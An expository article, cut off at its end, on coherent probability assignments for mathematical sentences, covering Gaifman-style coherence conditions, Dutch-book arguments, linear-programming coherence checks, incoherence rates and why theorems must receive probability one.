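# Coherent probabilities for mathematical statements, and why provable ones must get probability one

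## The rules a coherent assignment obeys

A coherent probability assignment gives every sentence of a mathematical language a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers must fit the logical relations between the sentences. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and any statement with a proof must get probability 1. Logicians have studied such assignments since the middle of the twentieth century. The assignments are of practical interest because people are often unsure about mathematics. Someone may think a conjecture is probably true before anyone has proved it, or want to estimate the result of a long calculation before they can run it.

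A particular 300-digit number is either prime or not, and repeating the test won't change that. A probability assigned to such a statement measures how unsure someone is about a sentence whose truth-value nobody has calculated. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, state explicitly that it does not describe a random variable. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, draw a parallel with the French mathematician Émile Borel's everyday example that a person can reasonably be unsure about a coin that has already landed if they haven't looked at it.

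### Sentences, proofs and theorems

A formal language is a set of symbols with a grammar that determines which strings of them are well formed. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) uses a language of arithmetic that has names for the natural numbers, symbols for addition and multiplication, variables that range over the natural numbers, connectives such as ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Two more connectives are →, where φ → ψ means "if φ then ψ", and ↔, where φ ↔ ψ means "φ exactly when ψ". Greek letters stand for arbitrary sentences.

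Only sentences, which are formulas with no free variables, get probabilities. The formula ∃y (x = y + y) has a free variable, x, so it is neither true nor false until x gets a value. Putting ∀x in front binds x and produces a sentence, which is false because it means that every number is even.

An axiom is a sentence accepted as a starting point. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, such as inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ. A simple program can check a proof, but finding one can take centuries. A theory T consists of some axioms and every sentence provable from them. Each of these provable sentences is a theorem of T, and "T proves φ" means that φ is a theorem of T. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem, and undecidable if neither it nor its negation is a theorem. T is consistent if it never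 proves both a sentence and its negation. Everything below assumes that T is consistent.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms state the basic facts about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. In PA, 2 + 2 = 4 is a theorem and 2 + 2 = 5 is refutable. PA also has undecidable sentences, by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The best-known one expresses that PA is consistent, using numbers as codes for proofs. PA can also describe, step by step, what a computer program does.

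An open conjecture is one that nobody has settled yet. It may have an undiscovered proof, an undiscovered refutation, or neither, and it is undecidable only if it has neither. This distinction is easy to forget, and most of the difficulty with coherent assignments comes from it.

### Why the probabilities go on sentences

Textbook probability follows the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in assigning probabilities to events, which are subsets of a sample space, the set of possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a die, where the outcomes are 1 to 6, "even" is the subset {2, 4, 6}, and its probability is 3/6. The same entry then gives corresponding axioms that assign probabilities to sentences instead. No sentence gets less than 0, logical truths get 1, and the probabilities of logically incompatible sentences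 add. For a die, it makes no difference whether one uses events or sentences.

Even in ordinary probability, people often make little use of the sample space. Scott and Krauss (1966), in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, observed that in the study of random processes it "all but disappears from view". People ask for the probability that some quantity X is at least zero, and rarely translate this into the measure of a set of points. Gaifman and Snir add that events are always described in some language, so one can assign the probability to the description. They don't offer this as an alternative to Kolmogorov's approach, since each sentence picks out the set of worlds in which it is true, and a probability on sentences is therefore also a measure on sets of worlds. The language adds structure that sets alone lack, such as how complicated a hypothesis is to state.

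In Gaifman and Snir's setting, worlds can differ on empirical matters, such as whether the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads, but arithmetic is the same in every world. An arithmetical sentence is therefore true in every world or in none, so their definition gives it probability 1 or 0, even if nobody knows which. This means the definition can't represent someone's uncertainty about a conjecture in number theory.

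Assigning probabilities to sentences partly avoids this problem, because the rules can depend on provability in T instead of truth in every world. A sentence undecidable in T can then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though it is either true or false of the natural numbers.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, trace the idea of a coherent assignment to Łoś (1955), in *On the axiomatic treatment of probability*, and Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. Gaifman and Snir instead credit Rudolf Carnap with the first programme of defining probabilities on formal sentences, though he worked with a small fragment of a language that had no quantifiers. They credit Gaifman with the step to a full first-order language (one with quantifiers over its objects, like the language of arithmetic). They also describe Łoś's variant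 as later than Gaifman's, which the dates of these two papers contradict, but perhaps they had another paper by Łoś in mind. Scott and Krauss then extended the approach to languages with infinitely long formulas. Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, build on the same work and address the problem that users of these assignments face, which is what probabilities the other sentences should get when some are already given.

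### The definition and what follows from it

The definition in *Inductive Coherence* is about as short as a definition can be. Let P be a function that takes each sentence of T's language to a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent with respect to T when two conditions hold:

1. If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves ¬(φ ∧ ψ), then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The second condition is that if two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

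The other familiar laws follow in a line or two each. Start with complements. T proves ¬(φ ∧ ¬φ), so condition 2 gives P(φ ∨ ¬φ) = P(φ) + P(¬φ). But φ ∨ ¬φ is a theorem, so the left side is 1, and hence

P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1.

Refutable sentences come next. If φ is refutable then ¬φ is a theorem with probability 1, which leaves 0 for φ.

Now suppose that T proves φ → ψ. Then T also proves that φ and ¬ψ are not both true, so condition 2 applies to that pair:

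P(φ ∨ ¬ψ) = P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ).

No probability exceeds 1, so P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). A conjecture can't be more probable than one of its corollaries. If T proves φ ↔ ψ, the inequality holds in both directions, so P(φ) = P(ψ). Rewording a conjecture therefore can't change its probability, even if the proof that the two wordings are equivalent is long and obscure.

One more law is useful. Any φ is equivalent to (φ ∧ ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ¬ψ), and the two halves exclude each other, so

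P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

The result about corollaries also holds when φ → ψ has no proof, as long as P gives it probability 1. In that case P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = 0, so the splitting law gives P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) ≤ P(ψ).

Authors often state more rules than they need. Hosni and Landes list the law about consequences as a separate axiom and concede that their list is slightly redundant. *Logical Induction* (2016), which cites Gaifman for the conditions, has a separate clause for refutable sentences. Gaifman and Snir begin with an axiom that equivalent sentences get equal values. These extra rules all follow from conditions like those above.

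The last axiom of Gaifman and Snir doesn't follow from the two coherence conditions. It requires the probability of a "there exists" sentence, P(∃v φ(v)), to be the least upper bound of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions φ(n₁) ∨ … ∨ φ(nₖ). For example, let φ(v) express that v is the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA refutes every instance φ(n), so every finite disjunction of instances gets probability 0, and the axiom then gives ∃v φ(v) probability 0 as well. Yet PA does not refute ∃v φ(v), because that would amount to PA proving its own consistency. An assignment can therefore satisfy the two conditions and give ∃v φ(v) probability 0.3. Two authors who both require their probabilities to respect logic may mean different things by it, so their lists of axioms are worth checking.

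The two conditions force P to give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so P can vary only on undecidable sentences. Gaifman showed that choosing these remaining values is equivalent to choosing a probability distribution over the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence.

### The splitting definition, and a gap in it

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* starts from the splitting law instead. It calls a function P with values from 0 to 1 coherent if provable sentences get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

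Assuming equivalent sentences get the same probability, this definition agrees with the first one. If φ and ψ provably exclude each other, we can split φ ∨ ψ on φ. The first part, (φ ∨ ψ) ∧ φ, is equivalent to φ. The second, (φ ∨ ψ) ∧ ¬φ, is equivalent to ψ, since ψ rules out φ. So P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ), which is condition 2. The clause about refutable sentences also becomes unnecessary. For a refutable φ, both φ ∧ φ and φ ∧ ¬φ are equivalent to φ, so splitting φ on itself gives P(φ) = P(φ) + P(φ), and P(φ) must be 0.

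But the three properties don't mention equivalence. Taken literally, they are rules about strings of symbols, and φ ∧ ψ is a different string from ψ ∧ φ. A commenter on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an online exposition of a draft paper that used a similar definition, could not derive P(φ ∧ ψ) = P(ψ ∧ φ), and no other commenter managed to either. The post's author added a note that he was no longer convinced the three rules were enough.

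They are not enough, and a counterexample is easy to build. Call the leftmost conjunct of a sentence that is not itself a conjunction its head. The head of (φ ∧ ψ) ∧ χ is the head of φ, and a sentence that is not a conjunction is its own head. Now take two undecidable sentences G and H, neither of them a conjunction, such that T leaves all four combinations of true and false open. Take two coherent assignments that disagree about them:

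- P₁ gives G ∧ H probability 0.75 and H probability 0.8.
- P₂ gives G ∧ H probability 0.25 and H probability 0.4.

We define a new assignment Q that takes its values from P₂ for sentences whose head is H and from P₁ for all other sentences.

Q has all three properties. Theorems get 1 and refutable sentences get 0, because P₁ and P₂ agree on those. Splitting holds because φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∧ ¬ψ all have the same head, so Q takes all three values from the same coherent assignment. But Q(G ∧ H) = 0.75 while Q(H ∧ G) = 0.25, even though the two sentences are equivalent. The probabilities of H and ¬H also sum to 0.6 instead of 1. The head of ¬H is ¬H itself, so Q(¬H) comes from P₁ and equals 0.2, while Q(H) comes from P₂ and equals 0.4.

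The commenters on the *Walkthrough* also found a repair, which is to turn the second conjunction round:

P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(¬ψ ∧ φ).

To see that this works, suppose first that φ is equivalent to ¬ψ. Splitting φ on ψ gives P(φ) = P(¬ψ ∧ φ), because φ ∧ ψ is refutable. Splitting ¬ψ on φ gives P(¬ψ) = P(¬ψ ∧ φ) + P(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and the last term is 0 because ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ is also refutable. So P(φ) = P(¬ψ), which means that every sentence gets the same value as any equivalent sentence that begins with a negation sign. Now suppose instead that φ and ψ are any two equivalent sentences. Both are equivalent to ¬¬φ, so both get its value.

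The definition also has to restrict values to the range from 0 to 1. The *Walkthrough* starts from functions that can take any real value, and its rules allow such a function to assign 100 to G and −99 to ¬G.

This distinction matters to someone who stores sentences as text and checks their probabilities mechanically, because Q would pass a check of the three properties but fail the two-condition definition. It doesn't matter to a logician who implicitly treats equivalent sentences as the same.

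### Weights on truth-value rows

Hosni and Landes describe probability as a unit of mass spread over valuations, which is simple to picture for a finite list of sentences. A valuation is a row of a truth table. It makes each basic sentence true or false, and this determines the truth-values of the compound sentences. Each row has a weight of at least 0, the weights sum to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the rows in which it is true. Any row that contradicts T gets weight 0.

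A coherent assignment has this form on any finite list of sentences. With two sentences A and B, the rows correspond to A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B, ¬A ∧ B and ¬A ∧ ¬B. These exclude each other, and it is a theorem that one of them holds, so their probabilities sum to 1 and can serve as the weights.

Suppose A and B are open conjectures about the natural numbers, and a mathematician assigns P(A) = 0.9, P(B) = 0.8 and P(A ∧ B) = 0.75. The weights of the four combinations of truth values for A and B follow by subtraction.

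| A | B | Weight | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.75 | P(A ∧ B), given |
| true | false | 0.15 | P(A) − P(A ∧ B) = 0.9 − 0.75 |
| false | true | 0.05 | P(B) − P(A ∧ B) = 0.8 − 0.75 |
| false | false | 0.05 | 1 − 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.05 |

Every compound of A and B now has a definite probability. A ∨ B is true in the first three rows, so P(A ∨ B) = 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.95. A → B is false only in the second row, so P(A → B) = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

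The mathematician did need to supply the third number, because no formula can compute the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its parts. Hosni and Landes show this with an example. Suppose θ has probability 1/2, so ¬θ also has probability 1/2. Then θ ∧ θ and θ ∧ ¬θ have parts with the same probabilities, but θ ∧ θ has probability 1/2 and θ ∧ ¬θ has probability 0.

P(A) and P(B) do limit P(A ∧ B) to a range, which the same authors credit to Maurice Fréchet in 1935. P(A ∧ B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if that is larger) and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), so here it must be between 0.7 and 0.8. This is because, if c stands for P(A ∧ B), the other three rows have weights 0.9 − c, 0.8 − c and c − 0.7, and c must be in that range for none of them to be negative. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, which is within the range and would be right if neither conjecture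 had any bearing on the other. The mathematician's 0.75 is a little higher, so learning that A is true should raise the probability of B from 0.8 to 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. A choice of 0.65 would put a weight of −0.05 on the last row, and anyone who bet at those prices would be open to a set of bets that loses money in every row.

With 0.75, the arithmetic is in order. But the table treats all four rows as open, and whether they are depends on what PA proves. If A has an undiscovered proof in PA, then PA rules out both rows in which A is false, and their total weight should be 0 instead of 0.1. P(A) should be 1, and P(A ∧ B) should equal P(B), which is 0.8, not 0.75. Nobody can yet tell whether the mathematician's numbers break the rules, but if A has such a proof, they have done so from the start.

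## Checking a finite list of probabilities

Subtraction was enough to find the weights on the rows for two conjectures and three numbers, but a longer list needs a general procedure. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, date the problem to 1854, when the English mathematician George Boole asked whether a set of stated probabilities is consistent and what it implies about the probabilities of other events. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, developed a method based on rows and weights for computer systems that reason from uncertain rules.

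### Searching for weights

Suppose someone has stated a probability for each of n sentences. The check has three steps:

1. Write down every combination of true and false for the n sentences. There are 2ⁿ of these rows.
2. Strike out every row that T refutes, meaning that T proves the sentences can't have those truth-values together.
3. Look for weights on the remaining rows, none of them negative and with a sum of 1, that reproduce every stated probability.

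The third step is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard software can solve.

Some coherent assignment to the whole language agrees with the list exactly when the weights exist. Each remaining row is consistent with T, so it can be extended to a valuation of every sentence that is also consistent with T. If the weights exist, averaging these valuations with those weights gives the assignment. Conversely, any coherent assignment that agrees with the list supplies the weights.

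For example, suppose someone assigns P(A) = 0.8, P(A → B) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.4. Three sentences make eight rows, and logic alone removes four of them, such as the one where A and A → B are true but B is false. Nilsson builds the rows as a tree, settling one sentence at a time and dropping a branch as soon as it becomes contradictory, which avoids writing out all eight. These four remain:

| A | A → B | B | Weight needed |
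|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| true | false | false | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| false | true | true | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| false | true | false | 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

A → B is false in only one row, so that row must have weight 0.3. This leaves 0.5 for the other row in which A is true. But B is also true in that row, and B has a total of only 0.4, so the row where A is false and B is true would need a weight of −0.1. The list is therefore incoherent.

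### Turning the failure into bets

Someone with an incoherent list is also vulnerable to a set of bets that loses money in every row. This is Bruno de Finetti's coherence theorem, and its original source is his *La prévision* (1937).

Hosni and Landes describe the betting set-up in terms of a bookmaker, whose probabilities we want to test, and a gambler. Each sentence has a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, and the bookmaker announces the sentence's probability as the ticket's price. The gambler then decides how many tickets to trade and whether to buy or sell them, so the bookmaker has to be willing to do either at the same price.

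Let pᵢ be the price of the i-th ticket, and let vᵢ be 1 if the sentence is true in a given row and 0 if it is false. Let sᵢ be the number of these tickets that the bookmaker buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. In that row the bookmaker gains

s₁(v₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ(vₙ − pₙ).

A sure loss is a choice of s₁, …, sₙ that makes this sum negative in every remaining row. By de Finetti's theorem, the gambler can find such a choice exactly when no coherent assignment agrees with the prices.

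In the example, the gambler makes the bookmaker buy one ticket on A and one on A → B, and sell one on B. The bookmaker pays 0.8 + 0.7 and receives 0.4, for a net cost of 1.1. The three tickets together return 1 if A is true, whether or not B is, and also if both are false. If A is false and B is true, the ticket on A → B pays 1 but the bookmaker owes 1 on B, so the return is 0. The bookmaker therefore loses 1.1 in the row where A is false and B is true, and 0.1 in the other three.

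Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the weights exist. Then the weighted average of each vᵢ is pᵢ, so the weighted average of the bookmaker's gain is 0, whatever tickets the gambler chose. The gain therefore can't be negative in every row.

The other half is easiest to see geometrically. Nilsson treats each row as a point whose coordinates are the truth-values of the sentences, written as 1s and 0s. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of these points, and they fill the solid whose corners are the rows. The example has four rows, so the solid is a tetrahedron. A point outside it must lie beyond one of its faces, and the equation of that face gives the bets. Here the face is P(A) + P(A → B) − P(B) = 1. The left side is at most 1 at every corner, but the bookmaker's prices make it 1.1. The coefficients 1, 1 and −1 are the numbers of tickets to trade on A, A → B and B.

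*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) uses the same fact as a lemma about linear programs. The printed lemma seems to be missing a "no", because it makes the two problems solvable together. In fact exactly one has a solution, so there are either weights, which show that the list is coherent, or losing bets, which show that it isn't. Anyone can confirm either by addition, provided they agree about which rows to strike out.

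De Finetti's condition is fairly weak. As *The fundamental theorems of prevision and asset pricing* points out, it allows someone to call a bet fair when its best possible outcome is 0. For example, a bookmaker can give an undecidable sentence probability 0 and sell tickets on it for nothing. The bookmaker can never gain anything and could lose 1 on each ticket, but the price is coherent because they don't lose in every row.

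### What a list implies about another sentence

The same calculation answers Boole's other question. Suppose the bookmaker keeps P(A) = 0.8 and P(A → B) = 0.7, and wants to price B. The row where A and B are both true still needs a weight of 0.5, and the row where A is true and B is false still needs 0.3. The remaining 0.2 can be split in any proportion between the two rows where A is false. P(B) is 0.5 if all of it goes to the row where B is false, and 0.7 if all of it goes to the row where B is true, so the coherent values of P(B) run from 0.5 to 0.7.

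De Finetti called the general result the fundamental theorem of probability. Given a coherent list and one more sentence, the coherent probabilities for that sentence form an interval, and two linear programs find its ends by making the sentence's total weight as small and as large as possible. Nilsson gives the formula for this case:

P(A) + P(A → B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A → B).

If A and A → B both have probability 1, the interval contains only 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary rule for inferring B from A and A → B. At lower probabilities the conclusion is less definite. A bookmaker who prices B outside the interval can be made to lose money for certain. For instance, if the bookmaker prices B at 0.75 and A → B at 0.7, the gambler sells the bookmaker a ticket on B and buys one on A → B. Whenever B is true, so is A → B, so the bookmaker's ticket never pays more than the gambler's, and the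 bookmaker loses at least 0.05.

The interval depends on which rows are left, so sentences that look alike can have different intervals. Nilsson also considers "something is P", "every P is Q" and "something is Q". The first two imply the third, so the lower bound is the same as before. But "something is Q" can be true when "every P is Q" is false, so its upper bound is 1. If the first two sentences have probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, "something is Q" can have any probability from 0.5 to 1.

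Walley and colleagues give a larger example, in which three football teams play each other once and someone assigns a probability to each of the 27 combinations of results. The combinations that make team X the winner have a total probability of 0.325. In five others, with a total probability of 0.205, the winner depends on goals scored or on a random draw. The probability that X wins is therefore between 0.325 and 0.53. The person then gives rough bounds on X's chances in each of those five cases, which narrows the interval to about 0.40 to 0.49.

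Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extended the theorem from exact probabilities to bounds and orderings, so someone can state that one conjecture is more probable than another without giving either an exact probability.

The conditional probability of B given A is P(A ∧ B)/P(A), so setting it to c gives the linear equation P(A ∧ B) = c × P(A). Walley and colleagues warn that this equation is reliable only if P(A) is above 0, because every value of c satisfies it when P(A) = 0. The probabilities in a list can also force another probability to be 0 even if the list contains no zeros. For example, if P(A) = 0.6 and P(A → B) = 0.4, then P(A ∧ B) must be 0.

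Coherence alone only limits P(B) to an interval, so choosing a single number requires another rule. One option in Nilsson's paper is to choose the weights with maximum entropy, which spreads them as evenly as the listed probabilities permit. Another is to approximate the new sentence by a linear combination of the old ones. In the example, both give P(B) = 0.6, the midpoint of the interval.

### The cost in propositional logic

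Propositional logic deals only with connectives such as "not", "and" and "or", so a computer can always check whether a row is contradictory by trying every way of making the basic sentences true or false. But fifty basic sentences can be made true or false in 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a quadrillion, and a list of fifty sentences can have just as many rows to check.

Very few rows need any weight. The n stated probabilities and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 give n + 1 equations. Georgakopoulos and colleagues use a standard result about linear programs to show that if any set of weights satisfies these equations, so does a set with at most n + 1 weights above 0. A coherent list of fifty sentences can therefore be proved coherent using at most 51 rows.

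Finding those rows can still be very hard. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When every stated probability is 1, the problem is to decide whether some row makes every sentence on the list true. This special case is called satisfiability, and it is the best-known NP-complete problem.

Probabilities also make some easy problems hard. Ordinary satisfiability can be solved quickly if every sentence is a basic sentence, the negation of one, or an "or" of two of these. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the version with probabilities is NP-complete even with this restriction. They translated a known hard problem into it, that of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match.

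For each point, the list gives probability 1/3 to each of three basic sentences, "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue". It gives probability 1 to sentences stating that no point has two colours and that connected points don't share one. If the network has a valid colouring, cycling the colours produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings weight 1/3 reproduces the list. Conversely, suppose the list is coherent. A point's three colours can't overlap and their probabilities sum to 1, so every row with positive weight gives each point exactly one colour. Connected points also get different colours in these rows, so each row is a valid colouring. A fast coherence check would therefore solve the colouring problem quickly.

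In practice, programs avoid writing out all the rows. Georgakopoulos and colleagues describe column generation, which keeps a small set of rows and repeatedly swaps in a new one that brings the weights closer to fitting. Finding the new row is another hard problem, equivalent to finding the row where the bookmaker does best against a proposed set of bets. If the bookmaker loses even in that row, the bets are a sure loss for the bookmaker. For sentences with at most two parts, this search is fast when the links between the basic sentences contain no loops.

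### Why arithmetic is harder

In arithmetic, we may be unable to finish even the second step of the check, because ruling out a row may require a proof that no one has found yet. Nilsson restricts his method to cases where we can determine whether a finite set of sentences is consistent.

A program can still detect every incoherent list eventually. It generates all the proofs in PA, and whenever a proof refutes a row, it strikes out that row and runs the linear program again. A finite list has finitely many rows, and each refutable row has a refutation of finite length, so the program strikes out every refutable row within some finite time. If the list is incoherent, the linear program then has no solution, and the program can output the losing bets. It never reports a coherent list as incoherent, because it strikes out only rows that PA refutes.

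There is no corresponding way to confirm coherence. A list whose only entry is P(φ) = 0 is coherent exactly when PA doesn't prove φ. If a program could confirm every coherent list, we could run it on this list alongside a search for a proof of φ, and one of the two would always finish. We could then decide, for any sentence, whether PA proves it. But no program can do this, a result that goes back to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936.

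Some lists are known to be coherent, such as one where every sentence has been proved and given probability 1. In most interesting cases, though, passing the check only means that nobody has yet found a proof that removes a row the weights depend on. The online post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* therefore describes coherent probabilities for logic as uncomputable, which is worse than taking too long to compute.

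A new proof can make a coherent list incoherent. Suppose the bookmaker raises P(B) to 0.6 and keeps P(A) = 0.8 and P(A → B) = 0.7. The new P(B) is within the interval, and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 reproduce the list. Then someone proves B → A in PA, which rules out the row where A is false and B is true. That row had a weight of 0.1. Without it, P(B) must be 0.5 if the other two probabilities stay the same, so the list is no longer coherent.

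The gambler now sells the bookmaker a ticket on B and buys one on A and one on A → B. The bookmaker receives 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9 and must pay out a net 1 in each of the three remaining rows, for a loss of 0.1. In the row that the proof removed, the bookmaker would have gained 0.9. Before anyone found the proof, the same bets looked like a reasonable gamble. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss shows a fault in the bookmaker's reasoning in that case.

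### Measuring the size of a fault

De Finetti's test only separates coherent lists from incoherent ones. A total price of 1.001 for tickets on a statement and its negation fails the test, just as a total of 1.9 does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) wanted to measure the difference in *Measures of incoherence*.

The amount of the sure loss isn't a good measure by itself, because the gambler can double it by trading twice as many tickets. So Schervish and colleagues divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that the gambler can achieve by choosing which tickets to trade. They consider three ways to measure the size of a single bet:

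- The bookie's escrow is the most that the bookmaker could lose on it.
- The gambler's escrow is the most that the gambler could lose on it.
- The neutral measure is the number of tickets.

If the bookmaker buys one ticket at 0.8, for instance, these are 0.8, 0.2 and 1. For a set of bets, the sizes add up. (Schervish and colleagues also consider using only the largest of the sizes, which gives higher rates.)

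One of their examples has three cases, exactly one of which must occur, and a bookmaker who will buy tickets on them at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. These prices sum to 1.6, so buying all three tickets loses 0.6 for certain. The gambler could also leave out the cheap ticket. The other two cost 1.5 and pay back at most 1, so the guaranteed loss is 0.5. Working out all three ratios gives:

| Measure of size | All three tickets | The two expensive tickets | Rate of incoherence |
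|---|---|---|---|
| Bookie's escrow | 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 | 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 | 0.375 |
| Gambler's escrow | 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.6/3 = 0.2 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The choice of measure therefore affects both the rate and which bets achieve it, so a rate is meaningful only when reported with its measure.

The neutral rate also has an interpretation that doesn't involve betting. By the same duality that connects weights and bets, it equals the smallest ε for which moving each price by at most ε can make the list coherent. In the earlier example with prices of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the bookmaker loses 0.1 on three tickets, so the neutral rate is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. Lowering the first two prices by that amount and raising the third by the same amount gives about 0.767, 0.667 and 0.433, which is coherent. Nilsson suggested this kind of repair, moving an inconsistent list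 to a nearby consistent one, but added that one might prefer to adjust some probabilities more than others.

The rates differ most for quantities that can have only one value, as is usual in mathematics. If PA proves a sentence, a ticket on it is worth 1 in every remaining row. Suppose one bookmaker sells that ticket at 0.3 and another at 0.999. The first is certain to lose 0.7 and the second 0.001. Schervish and colleagues show that neither escrow rate reflects this difference. With the bookie's escrow, the guaranteed loss is also the most the bookmaker could lose, so the rate is 1 for any wrong price on a constant. With the gambler's escrow, the size of the bet is 0 because the gambler can't lose anything, and dividing the loss by 0 makes the rate infinite. The neutral rate for a price p on a constant c is |c − p|, which is 0.7 for the first bookmaker and 0.001 for the second.

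This makes the neutral rate the natural choice for mathematical sentences. One drawback is that it depends on the units when the constant isn't a truth-value, so an estimate of a length has a rate a hundred times larger in centimetres than in metres. More importantly, calculating |c − p| requires knowing c, so a person who is unsure about a theorem can't work out how incoherent they are. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, still propose these rates as a guide for personal uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

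### Adding a price to a faulty list

The fundamental theorem doesn't help someone whose list is already incoherent, since no price for another sentence will repair it. But they may still need to price another sentence, and would want to do so without making the incoherence worse. For one important case, Schervish and colleagues worked out which new prices leave the rate of incoherence unchanged.

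Suppose exactly one of n cases must occur, and the bookmaker's prices for them sum to q. The bookmaker wants to price a quantity X that has a known value in each case. They can start with the pseudo-expectation of X, which is found by multiplying X's value in each case by the price of that case and adding the results. If the prices are coherent, this is the ordinary expected value. When q = 1, it is the only price for X that keeps the rate at 0.

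If q is below 1, a probability of 1 − q is missing. For the gambler's escrow, the bookmaker can multiply this missing probability by any number between the lowest and highest values of X, and add the product to the pseudo-expectation. For example, suppose three cases have prices 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and X is 0, 1 and 2 in these cases. The pseudo-expectation is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the missing probability is 0.1, so the bookmaker can price X anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 without raising the rate.

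The bookie's escrow is stricter. The bookmaker finds the lowest price allowed for X by spreading the missing probability evenly over every case except the one where X is highest, and the highest by excluding the case where X is lowest instead. In the example this allows prices from 0.75 to 0.85, so using the plain pseudo-expectation of 0.7 would make the bookmaker more incoherent by this measure.

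If q is above 1, there is surplus probability to remove. For the bookie's escrow, the price of X must be at least the pseudo-expectation minus (q − 1) times the highest value of X, and at most the pseudo-expectation minus (q − 1) times the lowest value. The price must also stay within the range of values that X can have. With the earlier prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, and the same X, the pseudo-expectation is 2.2, which is more than X can be. The bookmaker can choose any price from 1 to 2. This range is much wider than in the previous example because the gambler can already exploit the original prices so heavily that a poor price for X gives no further advantage.

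## Why a provable statement must get probability one

Under the definition of coherence, every theorem must have probability 1, even if its shortest proof is a million lines long and nobody has found it. Simple arithmetic shows that a weaker rule, such as one requiring certainty only for theorems with short proofs, would not work. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether people should hold their own opinions to this standard.

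### Certainty along a proof

Suppose we replace the demand about theorems with two weaker ones. Every axiom gets probability 1, including the basic laws of logic that a proof may start from, and for all sentences φ and ψ,

P(ψ) ≥ P(φ) + P(φ → ψ) − 1.

This is the lower bound in Nilsson's formula from the previous section. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, derives it from the addition law. The sentence φ → ψ is equivalent to ¬φ ∨ ψ, and the probability of an "or" is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so P(φ → ψ) ≤ 1 − P(φ) + P(ψ). Rearranging gives the inequality. It applies to a single use of modus ponens, the rule for inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ.

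We can set up first-order logic so that every line of a proof is a sentence and modus ponens is the only rule. Each line is then either an axiom, which has probability 1, or a sentence ψ that follows from two earlier lines φ and φ → ψ. If those earlier lines have probability 1, then P(ψ) ≥ 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. By induction, every line has probability 1, including the last one, which is the theorem.

The proof can be any length. It doesn't need to have been written down, because P assigns a probability to every sentence of the language, including intermediate lines that nobody has thought of. The requirement that theorems get probability one therefore follows from the same requirement for axioms and a rule about single proof steps.

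### When the premises are uncertain

Most people trust a long argument less than a short one. This is sensible when the premises are uncertain, and the same inequality limits how much confidence can be lost. If we call 1 − P(φ) the uncertainty of φ, then the uncertainty of ψ is at most the uncertainty of φ plus the uncertainty of φ → ψ.

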